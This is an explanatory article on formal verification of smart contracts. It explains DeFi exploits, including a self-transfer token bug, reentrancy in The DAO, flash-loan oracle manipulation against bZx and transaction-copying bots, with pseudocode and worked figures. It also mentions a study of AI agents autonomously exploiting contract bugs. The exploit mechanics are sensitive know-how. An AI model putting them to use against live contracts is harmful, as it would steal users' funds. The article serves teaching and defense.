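# Formal verification of smart contracts against automated exploitation

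## Smart contracts, decentralized finance and what it means to verify a contract

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves assets according to its code. People use these programs to trade, lend and send money without a bank or broker. Such financial services are called decentralized finance, or DeFi, and held more than $253 billion at their peak in December 2021. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) surveyed attacks on DeFi in *SoK* and counted at least $3.24 billion in losses over the four years to April 2022. Formal verification is meant to rule out the programming mistakes behind such losses. It uses software to prove mathematically that a contract satisfies stated properties for every possible input, under stated assumptions. The subject has become more pressing since 2025, when researchers showed that AI agents can find and exploit contract bugs by themselves.

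### Accounts, transactions and code

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain, each with its own copy, under rules that let them agree on the next entry. On Ethereum, which carried more than half of DeFi's value at the 2021 peak, the ledger consists of accounts. *Ethereum accounts*, part of the project's documentation, distinguishes two types. An externally owned account is controlled by whoever has its private key, a secret number used to produce signatures. A contract account has no key and is controlled only by its code. Both can hold ether (Ethereum's own currency) and tokens, which are assets tracked by other contracts. A contract account also has storage for its records.

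A contract runs only after someone with a key signs a transaction. According to *Transactions* in the same documentation, the transaction names a recipient, an amount of ether and, if the recipient is a contract, the function to run and its arguments. A validator, one of the computers that add blocks of transactions to the chain, executes the instruction and passes the result on to the rest of the network. The sender pays a fee for the computation. While it runs, a contract may call a second contract, which may call a third, so one signature can set off a long series of trades and loans across independently written services.

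Zhou and colleagues model all this as a function *T* that takes the current state of the ledger, *s*, and a transaction, *tx*, and returns a new state. *T* is atomic: either every operation inside *tx* takes effect or none does. The sender of a failed transaction still loses the fee, as Cyfrin Updraft's *The lifecycle of a transaction* notes. Atomicity protects ordinary users from paying for an exchange that only half completes, but it also means an attacker whose transaction fails loses only the fee. It also makes flash loans possible. These are loans without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same transaction, or the whole transaction is reversed.

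Programmers write contracts in a high-level language, usually Solidity. A compiler turns this source code into bytecode, the low-level instructions that the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM) runs. Once a transaction deploys the bytecode to an address, nobody can change it, though the contract's storage and balance can still change. Many projects use a fixed contract that forwards its calls to a replaceable one, which lets them swap in new code, but they have to build this in from the start. Tornado Cash, a service that hides the link between the sender and the recipient of a payment, was built without a way to replace its code. Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation later warned that a piece of cryptography it relied on was no longer secure. According to White's *Assume it's cooked*, its contracts held about $491 million and nobody could patch them, so the foundation told users to withdraw their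 money.

### Pools, lenders, stablecoins, bridges and oracles

A protocol is a set of contracts that together offer one service. A simple example is an exchange pool, a contract that holds reserves of two or more tokens and lets anyone trade against them at a price computed from the reserves. One common design keeps the product of two reserves constant. If a pool holds 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, the product is 20 million and the price of one ether is 2,000 dollars. A trader who pays in 100 ether raises the ether reserve to 200, so the dollar reserve must fall to 100,000. The trader receives the other 100,000 dollar tokens, or 1,000 per ether, and the price drops to 500. Large trades therefore move the price, and anyone with enough money can move it deliberately.

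A lending market takes deposits and lends them out against collateral. Since the contract has no way to pursue a borrower who defaults, it requires collateral worth more than the loan. When the debt reaches a set share of the collateral's value, anyone can repay it and take the collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. The choice of threshold and discount matters a good deal. *Web3 Security Auditor's 2024 Rewind* (Gingu, Lei and Ipsen) describes a lender called UWU that set the threshold at 90% and the liquidator's bonus at 10%. An attacker shifted a price by just 4%, which brought a loan to 93% of its collateral, and then liquidated it. With the bonus, repaying 93 yielded about 102 in collateral, but the position contained only 100, so the protocol paid the difference.

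A stablecoin is a token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar, often because a contract holds collateral behind each coin. A bridge connects two blockchains by locking tokens on one and issuing matching tokens on the other. The new tokens have value only while the original tokens stay locked.

Contracts cannot look anything up outside their own chain, so a lending market needs an oracle to supply the price of ether. Some oracles are services that copy prices from conventional exchanges onto the chain. Other protocols read the current price of an exchange pool, which an attacker can distort. A token system called HYDT issued new tokens against deposits at a pool's price. According to Gingu and colleagues, an attacker took a flash loan, bought nearly everything on one side of the pool and then minted HYDT at the distorted rate. External feeds can also fail. White, in *Hydration exploited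 for $2.23 million*, describes how someone forged a price update so that a little collateral appeared to be worth billions of dollars, then borrowed against it. In such a case, the lending code can work exactly as its developers intended and still lose the money.

### Why a bug pays at once

Smart contracts hold money inside the program, so an attacker can steal it directly by exploiting a bug. Most other software bugs take a further step to profit from. A thief who copies a customer database, for example, still has to find a buyer for it. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, chose contracts for their study of AI agents because the code and its transactions are public and software handles every transfer without human involvement, so a vulnerability can allow direct theft. They could put a dollar figure on each bug by running the attack on a simulated copy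 of the blockchain. The amount an exploit earned depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time, and had no meaningful correlation with the complexity of the code.

There is also little chance to reverse a payment. According to Cyfrin Updraft, a transaction is usually confirmed in about 12 seconds and becomes final after about 12.8 minutes. Reversing a final block would require an attack on the network, which *Transactions* estimates would cost many billions of dollars. A contract executes whatever its code permits, whereas a bank that notices a strange transfer can hold it and call the customer.

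Zhou and colleagues found that 103 of the attacks they examined (56%) did not fit into a single atomic transaction, so a defender who was watching had some time to step in.

### A token whose balances must add up

The terms of verification are easiest to learn on a token, the smallest useful contract. Ethereum's token standard, ERC-20, requires functions that return any holder's balance, transfer tokens, and return the total supply. If Alice has 100 tokens and Bob has 50, and they are the only holders, the total supply should be 150. *Money grows on (proof-)trees* (2021), a paper on token standards, points out that most contracts store the total as a separate number to save computation. The stored total can therefore differ from the sum of the balances.

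A specification is the precise list of properties that a contract is supposed to have. For this token, one entry would be

$$\sum_{a} \text{balance}(a) = \text{totalSupply}$$

where *a* ranges over all addresses. This is an invariant: it must hold before and after every transaction. Other entries describe single functions. For minting, the creation of new tokens, Elad, Rain and colleagues (2021), in *Summing Up Smart Transitions*, list three conditions: the recipient's balance rises by the minted amount, every other balance stays as it was, and the sum of all balances rises by exactly that amount.

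A correct transfer first checks that the sender has enough. It then subtracts the amount from the sender's balance, saves the result, reads the recipient's balance and adds the amount to that. A faulty version, which looks just as reasonable, reads both balances at the start:

```
senderBalance    = balances[sender]
recipientBalance = balances[recipient]
balances[sender]    = senderBalance - amount
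balances[recipient] = recipientBalance + amount
```

The two versions behave identically when Alice pays Bob. But if Alice pays herself 50, the faulty version reads her balance of 100 twice, writes 50, and then overwrites it with 150.

| Transfer, starting from Alice 100 and Bob 50 | Alice | Bob | Sum | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sends Bob 30, either version | 70 | 80 | 150 | 150 |
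| Alice sends herself 50, correct version | 100 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| Alice sends herself 50, faulty version | 150 | 50 | 200 | 150 |

Her balance doubles each time she sends all of it to herself. Twenty such transfers turn 100 tokens into more than 104 million, which she can sell to an exchange pool for something of value.

In March 2024 someone exploited this mistake to create new tokens of Super Sushi Samurai, a game on the messaging app Telegram, and sold them for 1,310 wrapped ether (ether in token form), then worth $4.6 million. The seller called it a rescue and promised that users would get their money back, according to The Block's *Telegram game Super Sushi Samurai's LP wallets drained for $4.6 million*. Two months later a token called GPU lost about $32,000 the same way. Verichains' *The hidden danger of self transfers* traces that loss to the contract reading both balances in advance.

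A test runs the code on chosen inputs and compares the result with the expected one. In December 2025 an entry on CodeHawks (2025), a platform for code-review contests, demonstrated the same bug in another token with a short test in which Alice starts with 100, sends herself 50 and ends up with 150. A developer who didn't think of testing a transfer to oneself could write a thousand tests in which one person pays another, and the faulty code would pass them all. Security Alliance's *Formal verification* gives an example that is even harder to guess, a function that fails on the input 99, which unit tests would miss unless one of them used that number.

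In an audit, experts spend a limited time reviewing a specific version of specific code, and the audit covers only what they were given. Auditors can spot problems that nobody thought to test for, but they can also miss them. Rekt's *Super Sushi Samurai* records that an audit of Super Sushi Samurai's code missed the bug.

A proof covers every input at once. Let *S* be the sum of all balances and *n* the amount of a transfer. If sender and recipient differ, one balance falls by *n* and another rises by *n*, so the new sum is *S* − *n* + *n* = *S*. If they are the same account, the correct version lowers its balance by *n* and raises it again, and the sum is still *S*. The function never changes the recorded total, so if the sum and the total agreed before the transfer, they agree after it. If the same argument holds for every other function, and the two figures agree at deployment, the invariant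 holds after any number of transactions. For the faulty version, the argument fails when sender and recipient are the same account, because the sum becomes *S* + *n* while the total does not change. A prover, a tool that searches for such proofs automatically, can report that case as a counterexample even if nobody suspected self-transfers beforehand, because "for all senders and recipients" includes them.

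Those few lines of algebra are hard for a machine because the number of addresses has no upper limit and, as Elad and colleagues explain, standard automated reasoners cannot express a sum of arbitrary length. They extended ordinary arithmetic with such sums. They showed that a computer can always decide whether a formula holds in a restricted language, with one set of balances and neither addition nor comparison of size, because it needs to examine only a bounded number of addresses. They also proved that no general decision procedure exists for the full language with three sets of balances. Existing tools still handled their 31 benchmark problems once the team re-encoded the sums by treating each coin as a separate object.

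The greater difficulty is choosing what to prove. Suppose the transfer function did not check who called it, so that Bob could move Alice's 100 tokens to himself. The balances would go from 100 and 50 to 0 and 150, but their sum would remain 150, so the invariant would still hold. To rule out this theft, the specification needs another property, for instance that a balance can fall only with its owner's permission. Xiao and colleagues' agents found a token with a related problem, a function meant to estimate rewards that credited the caller with extra tokens. The sum invariant would catch this if the recorded total stayed the same. If the function also raised the total, catching it would require a rule about who may create tokens. Solidity's *SMTChecker and Formal Verification*, the manual for a prover built into the compiler, warns that users must still check whether the specification is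 what they wanted.

Like audits, proofs apply only to the specific code that was checked. Certora's *Formal Verification Report AAVE Token V3*, on the token of a large lending protocol, identifies the contract file, its two parent files and the exact version the company ran through its prover. A later edit to any of those files would require a new run. Volunteers contributed 275 properties, of which 240 passed Certora's review.

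### Two meanings of "verified"

Block explorers, websites that display what is on a blockchain, label many contracts "Verified". The label refers to source code verification, which establishes only that the published source matches the code on the chain and involves no proof. Ethereum's documentation, in *Verifying smart contracts*, distinguishes it from formal verification. The developer submits the source and the compiler settings, and the explorer recompiles the source with those settings and compares the output with the bytecode at the contract's address. If the two match, the explorer publishes the source with the label.

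Comments and variable names do not affect the instructions that the compiler produces, so a dishonest developer can publish a source with misleading names and still pass the check. An "exact match" prevents this by also comparing a fingerprint of the original source files, which the compiler normally appends to the bytecode. None of these checks examines what the code does, so the faulty token above would earn the label as easily as the correct one. Sourcify, a service that performs such checks, warns in its guide *What is source code verification?* that a verified contract is not necessarily safe to use.

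The check is still useful to anyone relying on a proof. A proof about source code applies to the live contract only if the contract's bytecode was compiled from that source and the compiler translated it correctly.

Xiao and colleagues write that 23,500 of 39,000 actively traded tokens, about 60%, had "verified source code". They use "verified" as block explorers do, to mean that outsiders can read the source. In reports of thefts, an "unverified contract" is likewise one whose developers never published the source, so a thief or would-be rescuer had to work from the bytecode.

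## Reentrancy and the first verification tools after the 2016 DAO hack

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum, using code by the German company Slock.it. It had no managers. Investors bought tokens with ether and voted, in proportion to their holdings, on which ventures to fund. By the end of its token sale in May 2016, it had raised about 11.5 million ether, then worth $150 million and around 15% of all the ether in existence. On June 17, an attacker moved about 3.6 million of that ether into a contract of their own. Morris (2016), in *Blockchain-based Venture Capital Fund Hacked for $60 Million*, put the loss at about a third of the fund.

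The DAO attacker exploited reentrancy, a bug that let them call back into the contract before it had finished updating its records. Much of the early research on verifying contracts aimed to detect this bug.

### Ten withdrawals from one deposit

On Ethereum, sending ether to a contract can also run that contract's code. A program that pays someone may therefore hand over control to a stranger's program and wait for it to finish. Suppose a contract holds a pot of 100 ether, of which the attacker deposited 10 and other people 90. It lets depositors take their money out like this:

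```
amount = credit[caller]
if amount > 0:
    send amount to caller
    credit[caller] = 0
```

An ordinary user calls the function once, receives the money and ends up with a credit of zero. The attacker calls it from a contract that calls the function again when it receives ether. The first call is still waiting at the third line, so the credit is still 10, and the second call pays out another 10.

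| Moment | Pot | Attacker's recorded credit | Attacker has received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Call 1 has sent its payment | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Call 2, made from inside call 1, has sent its payment | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| Call 10, made from inside call 9, has sent its payment | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| All ten calls have finished | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The attacker's code has to stop after ten rounds, since a failed payment could undo the whole transaction. As the ten calls finish, each sets the attacker's credit to zero, too late to prevent the theft. The other depositors still have a recorded credit of 90, but the contract has no money left to pay them.

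Swapping the last two lines stops the theft. The first call reads the credit of 10, sets it to zero and then pays. When the attacker's contract calls back, the function reads a credit of zero and pays nothing, so the pot stays at 90. The general remedy given in *A Survey of Security Vulnerabilities in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2021) is for a contract to update its records before it sends ether. Developers can also add a lock that refuses a second call until the first has finished, though a compiler bug broke such locks in several pools of the exchange Curve in 2023.

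The DAO's code contained the same mistake in a more complicated form. Investors could not withdraw ether directly. They had to "split" from the fund, which moved their share into a new contract, called a child DAO, where it stayed for 27 days. *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016) describes the function responsible, `splitDAO`. The function calculated the investor's share from their token balance, moved that much ether to the child DAO, paid any reward due and then set the balance to zero. The reward payment ran the attacker's contract, which called `splitDAO` again while the balance was unchanged, so each call sent another full share to the child DAO.

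### The warnings

Three weeks before the theft, Mark, Zamfir and Sirer had called for a halt to the fund's investments. Their paper, *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on "The DAO"* (2016), listed seven concerns, all about the incentives that the fund's rules gave investors and none about reentrant calls. For instance, anyone who voted on a proposal could not leave the fund until voting closed, so an investor who disliked a proposal was safer leaving than voting no, and bad proposals could pass. They also warned that a hostile investor could follow someone into a child DAO and trap that person's money there.

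Reentrancy was also known before the theft. According to Hacking Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016), an audit of the Ethereum Virtual Machine by the security firm Least Authority had identified it as a danger to applications, and the designer of Solidity had reviewed The DAO's code. In early June a developer mentioned the attack on GitHub, and the entrepreneur Peter Vessenes wrote about it on his blog. Developers of another project, Maker, read the post and successfully attacked their own contract. A member of The DAO's forum then found the same weakness in the fund's code for paying rewards. CoinDesk's *Leaderless DAO Put to the Test Following Ethereum Vulnerability* (2016) traced this chain of messages three days before the theft. By then Slock.it had written a fix, but it still needed approval from some 23,000 voting members.

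Slock.it also said that no money was at risk. Techdirt's *Lessons From The Downfall Of A $150M Crowdfunded Experiment In Decentralized Governance* (2016) reproduces a June 12 message to that effect. So people had found the type of bug, located an instance in this contract and written a fix, but they underestimated its extent and could not replace the running code in time.

### The fork and Ethereum Classic

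The 27-day wait also applied to the attacker, which gave everyone else time to act. Volunteers used the same exploit to move about 8.1 million ether into their own child DAOs for safekeeping, according to BitMEX's *Revisiting "The DAO"*. To freeze the rest, Ethereum's developers first proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the rules that would make miners (the computers that then assembled blocks) reject any transaction involving the stolen ether. A Hacking Distributed post of June 28, 2016 showed that someone could abuse this rule by sending transactions that ran a long computation and touched the attacker's contract only at the end. Miners would have to run the computation, discard the result and collect no fee. The developers then dropped the soft fork proposal.

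The remaining option was a hard fork, a rule change that splits the chain unless everyone adopts it. On July 20, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved about 12 million ether from the attacker's and the volunteers' contracts into a recovery contract. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that roughly 85% of miners had adopted the fork. Investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether. The fork left earlier blocks in place and changed the balances directly, without any transaction signed by the owners.

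Supporters could cite a vote weighted by ether holdings, in which 87% favoured the fork (Futurism, *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done*). The Ethereum Foundation was still uneasy about its role. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the foundation's blog, Wilcke (2016) wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that no single entity could make the decision. Opponents, whose principle was "Code is law", kept the original chain running under the name Ethereum Classic. Their declaration of independence called the vote unrepresentative and cited Ethereum's promise of applications that run exactly as programmed. They argued that if a majority could undo one transfer because it disapproved, no transfer was safe, and ether that had passed through the wrong hands was worth less than other ether.

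The theft was never reversed on Ethereum Classic, where BitMEX estimated in late 2017 that the attacker still controlled tokens worth about $60 million. On the main Ethereum chain, about 75,000 ether that investors never collected now finances a security fund, which Gitcoin's *TheDAO Security Fund* (2026) valued at over $220 million.

The fork was a poor precedent for later victims. It was possible because the stolen money stayed in place for weeks and because The DAO held so much of the currency that most users had some reason to care.

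Hacking Distributed's author doubted that the theft counted as a hack, because The DAO had no specification and hardly any comments in its code. This gap matters for verification because, without a separate statement of what the contract should do, the only description of its intended behavior was the code the attacker had exploited.

### Tools that search for the bug

On the day of the attack, Buterin (2016) told developers in *Critical Update Re: DAO Vulnerability* not to put more than about $10 million into a contract until better tools existed. He added that formal verification and symbolic execution tools were prime candidates for grants.

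Symbolic execution runs a program with unknowns in place of concrete inputs. At each branch, the tool records the condition for going one way or the other, then uses a solver to check whether any actual input meets all the conditions along a path. Oyente, which Luu, Chu and colleagues presented in *Making Smart Contracts Smarter* (2016), did this on bytecode, so it could examine contracts whose developers had published no source. To detect reentrancy, it checked at each outgoing call whether the conditions for reaching that call would still hold if someone called the contract again at that moment. In the example above, the condition is that the caller's credit exceeds zero. The credit is still 10 when the contract pays, so the tool reports a bug.

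Luu and colleagues collected 19,366 contracts, all those on Ethereum as of May 5, 2016, and Oyente flagged 8,833 of them, or 46%. The Morning Paper's *Making smart contracts smarter* (2017) gives the breakdown:

| Problem reported by Oyente | Contracts |
|---|---|
| The contract ignores the failure of a call it made | 5,411 |
| The result depends on the order of transactions | 3,056 |
| Reentrancy | 340 |
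| The result depends on a block's timestamp, which miners can shift | 83 |

The DAO was among the 340. The contracts date from six weeks before the theft, but the paper came out after it, so the finding was not a missed warning.

A warning from Oyente also did not prove that a contract was exploitable. *Towards Safer Smart Contracts* (2018) notes that people confirmed the reports by hand only where they had source code. In *Smart Contract Vulnerabilities* (2019), Perez and Livshits searched the blockchain for attacks on 23,327 contracts that six research projects had reported as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited 1.98% of them, for at most 8,487 ether. A vulnerable contract can go unexploited because nobody has noticed the bug or because it holds nothing worth stealing, so the figure is not a false-alarm rate. But it does suggest that Oyente's list of 8,833 flagged contracts would have been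 of limited help in deciding which ones to worry about.

In *Formal Verification of Smart Contracts* (2016), Bhargavan and colleagues set out to prove facts about contracts by translating them into F*, a programming language whose type system can express detailed properties and check them with a solver. They built one translation from Solidity and another from bytecode, aiming to prove that a compiled contract behaves like its source. The prototype covered only part of Solidity and could handle 46 of the 396 contracts they collected.

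Any proof about bytecode requires an exact definition of what each instruction does. In *Defining the Ethereum Virtual Machine for Interactive Theorem Provers* (2017), Hirai defined every instruction in a language that can be converted to the input of several proof assistants, which are programs that check each step of a proof as a person builds it. He tested the definition on the standard test suite for Ethereum software, then used it to prove safety properties of some contracts. Unlike Oyente, this approach could establish almost any property, but someone had to state the property and do much of the proof by hand.

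### A definition of harmless callbacks

Banning callbacks altogether would have removed reentrancy, but many legitimate contracts use them. Grossman, Abraham and colleagues (2018), in *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts*, worked out which ones are harmless. A callback to a contract *o* occurs when *o* calls another contract and, before that call returns, something calls *o* again. Take a complete execution π, from the first call until every call has returned. It is effectively callback free (ECF) for *o* if the same result was possible without callbacks:

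$$\exists\,\pi' \text{ with no callback to } o:\quad \text{start}_o(\pi') = \text{start}_o(\pi)\ \text{ and }\ \text{end}_o(\pi') = \text{end}_o(\pi)$$

Here start and end are the contents of *o*'s own records, including its ether balance, before and after the run. The alternative run π′ may consist of several separate calls, one after another. It must use the same code for *o*, but the other contracts may have any code. A contract is ECF if all its possible executions are ECF.

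The theft of the 100 ether violates this condition. It starts with a pot of 100 and credits of 10 and 90, and ends with an empty pot and credits of 0 and 90. Without callbacks, every deposit or withdrawal changes the pot and the total credits by the same amount, so the two stay equal and no sequence of calls can end with an empty pot and credits of 90. The repaired contract meets the condition because the attacker's nested call pays nothing and would have had the same effect after the first call finished.

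Grossman and colleagues proved that checking the definition directly is impossible in general, even for a single execution, so they used a stricter condition borrowed from databases. Two operations conflict if they touch the same record and at least one of them writes to it. An execution passes if its steps can be rearranged so that no call is nested inside another, while the steps within each call and every conflicting pair stay in their original order. In the faulty contract, the inner call cannot move before the outer call, because the outer call reads the credit before the inner call sets it to zero. It cannot move after the outer call either, because the outer call writes the credit after the inner call has read it. A program can quickly detect that no valid rearrangement exists by representing the ordering constraints as a graph and looking for a cycle.

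The team built this check into Ethereum's software and ran it over the chain's history up to June 23, 2017. It caught the attack on The DAO and attacks on contracts with similar flaws, and found only one legitimate contract that broke the rule. The check added negligible running time. If Ethereum had enforced it in 2016, it could have cancelled the theft as it happened. Oyente did worse. It was given several repaired versions of the example contract and still reported reentrancy in all of them.

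### Why this bug suited automatic checking

ECF compares a contract's behavior with callbacks to its behavior without them. Because the definition doesn't refer to deposits, votes or investments, it works for a fund, a wallet or a game, and a tool can apply it to thousands of contracts without knowing their purpose. It also answers the complaint that The DAO had no specification of what a split should do, since a split that only works from inside another split is suspicious whatever the developers intended.

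Few other mistakes are as easy to describe in general terms as reentrancy. The voting flaws that Mark and colleagues found were flaws only because The DAO was supposed to pick good investments, and an ECF check would have missed them all. It would also miss the bug in the faulty token that doubles Alice's balance when she pays herself, since that transfer involves no callback. Catching that bug requires knowing that the contract is a token and that its balances should add up to the recorded total.

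Grossman and colleagues found the same division of labor when they verified their repaired DAO with the prover Dafny. Because the contract was ECF, they could ignore what other contracts might do during a call, which made the proof much simpler. They still had to specify the property to prove, which was that all the credits add up to the money the contract holds.

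## Flash loans and copying bots before AI agents

The DAO's attacker needed tokens in the fund and an exploit written for its code. By 2020, a thief who lacked the money for an attack could sometimes borrow almost any sum for the length of one transaction with a flash loan. Thieves could also sometimes use bots to copy someone else's exploit in the seconds before it took effect, instead of writing their own.

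### How a flash loan works

A borrower first writes a contract that contains the whole plan for the money. A single transaction then goes through these steps:

1. The borrower's contract asks a lending contract for, say, 7,500 ether.
2. The lending contract sends the ether and calls the borrower's contract.
3. The borrower's contract trades, deposits or borrows elsewhere, as its author programmed it to.
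4. It returns the 7,500 ether plus any fee.
5. The lending contract checks its balance. If money is missing, it raises an error, which reverses the entire transaction, including the transfer in step 2.

Because the transaction is atomic, the lender's only risk is a bug in its own code, regardless of who borrows the money or why. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* that anyone can borrow everything in the pool. By September 2020, the lending protocol Aave had more than $1 billion available for flash loans, at a fee of 0.09%.

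Most flash loan borrowers used the money for liquidations or to profit from price differences between exchanges. On July 31, 2020, for example, a trader borrowed about $2 million in one stablecoin, swapped it for another in one pool of the exchange Curve, swapped it back in a second pool and made about $16,000. Without flash loans, only someone with about $2 million could have made that trade.

### The bZx attacks

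bZx, a protocol for lending and leveraged trading, lost money to flash-loan attacks on February 15 and 18, 2020. The February 18 attack took place entirely within one transaction. bZx let customers borrow ether against sUSD, a dollar stablecoin, and took the price of sUSD from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The market rate was 268.30 sUSD for one ether. As Qin and colleagues reconstructed it, the attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether from bZx and spent 4,417.86 of it on sUSD:

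| Seller | Ether paid | sUSD received (rounded) | sUSD per ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniswap | 540 | 92,400 | 171.15 |
| Kyber | 360 | 63,600 | 176.62 |
| Synthetix | 3,517.86 | 943,800 | 268.30 |

The first two purchases pushed up the price of sUSD on the exchanges that bZx used for price data. One ether bought about 106 sUSD on Uniswap and 108 on Kyber, so each sUSD appeared to be worth about two and a half times as much as before. The price on Synthetix had not moved, and the attacker bought most of the sUSD there.

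The attacker then deposited all 1,099,841 sUSD with bZx as collateral. bZx required collateral worth 1.5 times the loan. The deposit would have supported a loan of about 2,730 ether at the market rate, but bZx used the distorted rate and lent 6,799.27. Together with the 3,082.14 ether left over from the flash loan, this gave the attacker 9,881.41 ether. The attacker repaid the 7,500 ether flash loan and kept 2,381.41, worth more than $600,000. The transaction fee was $118.79. The collateral was worth only about 4,100 ether, so the attacker had no reason to repay bZx to reclaim it, and bZx's lenders lost about 2,700 ether.

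If bZx had proved beforehand that every new loan has collateral worth at least 1.5 times the loan's value, the proof would have remained true throughout the attack. The rule calculates worth from the price the oracle reports, and the attack exploited the assumption that this price reflects the market.

The algebra of an exchange pool shows how weak it was. Take a pool with *x* ether and *y* sUSD that keeps their product constant, so the rate is *r* = *y*/*x*. If someone pays in *b* ether, the pool is left with *x* + *b* ether and *xy*/(*x* + *b*) sUSD, and the new rate is

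$$r' = \frac{xy}{(x+b)^2} = r\left(\frac{x}{x+b}\right)^2$$

Uniswap's pool held about 880 ether and 243,441 sUSD, a rate of 277 sUSD per ether. With *b* = 540 ether, the formula gives a rate of 106, which matches the attack. A large enough *b* can lower the rate to any level above zero.

Flash loans let people distort a price this far without having the capital themselves, so a specification can no longer assume that an attacker has limited capital. It has to hold for every amount *b* up to the total that flash lenders offer, which the protocol's developers don't control. A prover can cover all of these amounts, but the benefit is lost if the user assumes that the oracle is always right. A flash loan ends with its transaction, so it can't fund a distortion that has to last for several blocks. An oracle that averages prices over time is therefore harder to manipulate this way.

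The February 15 attack exploited a more ordinary mistake, a safety check that bZx's code did not invoke properly. Using a flash loan of 10,000 ether from another lender, dYdX, the attacker placed a leveraged bet on bZx that made the protocol buy tokenized bitcoin on Uniswap at three times the market price. This left the attacker's position worth less than its debt, and the check should have rejected it. The attacker made 1,193.69 ether. A simple invariant that no position may end a transaction owing more than it is worth would have helped. A prover that allowed for any exchange price could have returned a position like the attacker's as a counterexample.

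Qin and colleagues also showed that the February 18 attacker had chosen the amounts badly. They wrote the attack's steps as equations and had a standard optimizer choose how much to spend at each one, which took 13 milliseconds on average. After adjusting the amounts to fit the block size of the time, they found that the same attack would have earned 4,167 ether. A person still had to devise the sequence of steps before the optimizer could tune the amounts.

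Other attackers soon adopted the technique. *Security Analysis of DeFi* (2022) lists flash-loan attacks on Harvest Finance ($24 million, October 2020), Cream Finance ($130 million, October 2021) and Beanstalk Farms ($182 million, April 2022). In the survey by Zhou and colleagues, attacks on price oracles were the most common type of DeFi incident, at 15%.

### Profit from the order of transactions

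After a sender signs a transaction, it spreads from computer to computer and waits in the mempool, the collection of pending transactions, until someone includes it in a block. On Ethereum, miners did this until 2022, and validators have done it since. In 2019, a new Ethereum block appeared about every 15 seconds. While the transaction waits, anyone can read it and simulate its effect.

Whoever assembles a block decides the order of its transactions, and usually puts those with the highest fees first. Someone who sees a profitable transaction can therefore get ahead of it by offering a higher fee, which is called frontrunning. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder et al., 2019) documents bots competing this way. On November 15, 2018, someone offered to buy an obscure token at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ether and sell them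 to this buyer for 0.93. Two bots bid for first place by resubmitting their transactions with ever higher fees. The winner raised its offer more than fivefold in five seconds and still kept about 0.77 ether, then worth $260. The loser paid a smaller fee for its failed transaction.

Daian and colleagues defined miner extractable value (MEV) as the total that miners can earn by manipulating transactions. It can exceed what a miner earns honestly. In one block, a bot made almost 101.6 ether from a pricing error at the exchange Bancor, when the reward for producing the block was 3 ether. The team warned that such sums could make it worthwhile for miners to rewrite recent blocks and take the profit themselves.

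Most MEV came from ordinary trading. In a sandwich attack, for instance, a bot detects a large pending purchase, buys first, and sells after the purchase drives up the price. *Quantifying Blockchain Extractable Value* (Qin, Zhou and Gervais, 2021) estimated that traders made $540.54 million from sandwich attacks, liquidations and arbitrage between December 2018 and August 2021.

### Copying without understanding

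A bot that looks for sandwich attacks has to recognize a trade. A generalized frontrunner copies any profitable transaction, whatever it does:

```
for each pending transaction tx:
    copy = tx with the bot's address in place of the sender's
    gain = simulate(copy)
    if gain > fee:
        submit copy with a higher fee than tx
```

*Ethereum is a Dark Forest* (Robinson and Konstantopoulos, 2020) describes an encounter with copying bots. A Uniswap user had accidentally sent about $12,000 worth of tokens to an exchange pool's own contract, where anyone who called a certain function could collect them. Robinson, of the investment firm Paradigm, wanted to rescue the money but expected bots to copy the rescue. His team therefore split it into two transactions. The first would activate a contract that could collect the money, and the second would tell that contract to collect it, so a bot's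 simulation of the second alone would fail. Both had to land in the same block. The service the team used to submit transactions rejected the second because it looked certain to fail, and by the time they got it through, the first was already on the chain. A bot could now simulate the second transaction successfully, and someone took the money within seconds.

The tokens had sat unnoticed in the public record for about eight hours, but they were taken almost as soon as a transaction showed how to collect them.

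Qin and colleagues published the first concrete version of the copying algorithm in their study of extractable value. It could have earned $35.37 million when run over 32 months of past transactions. Traders could defend against copying by putting the profitable steps in a contract that only accepted calls from their own address. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Chaliasos and colleagues, 2023) presents APE, a tool that gets around this defense. APE first runs the original transaction to identify which accounts profit. It then runs a copy from its own address and traces where the change of address sends the code down a different branch, such as one that rejects unauthorized callers. Finally, it duplicates the contracts involved, removes those checks, redirects the payments to itself and tests the result. This took 0.07 seconds on average, well within the roughly 13 seconds Ethereum then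 took to produce a block.

On past transactions from August 2021 to July 2022, the method could have earned $148.96 million on Ethereum and $42.70 million on the compatible BNB Smart Chain. It could have copied 13 known DeFi attacks on Ethereum and 22 on BNB Smart Chain. These totals assume a miner who sees every transaction, can always go first and faces victims unaware of the tool, so a real bot would have earned less. But the method's speed was measured, and it means that a thief who broadcast an exploit publicly could lose the proceeds to a bot that copied it without analyzing the bug. People could also copy an exploit by hand, as many did when the Nomad bridge failed in 2022.

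Qin and colleagues suggested using APE for defense: a miner could copy an attack, get in first and return the money to the victims.

APE also found five previously unreported vulnerabilities. The largest was in a contract that forwarded deposits to a second contract, called a vault. Anyone could call the forwarding function and specify any vault, including their own. When APE copied an ordinary deposit, it substituted a vault that paid the bot, and this would have worked on deposits worth $28.58 million. APE found the flaw only because a legitimate user had already called the function with valid arguments while there was money to take.

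### Private channels

To avoid copying bots, a rescuer can bypass the mempool and send a transaction directly to whoever assembles the next block. Services such as Flashbots began offering this while Ethereum still had miners. Qin and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 rescue transactions in their Ethereum sample had probably taken a private route. Ordinary traders also use these channels to avoid sandwich attacks. Mancino and Rezzoli (2025) report in *Sandwiched and Silent* that the private share of Ethereum transactions rose from about 32% in November 2024 to 50% in February 2025.

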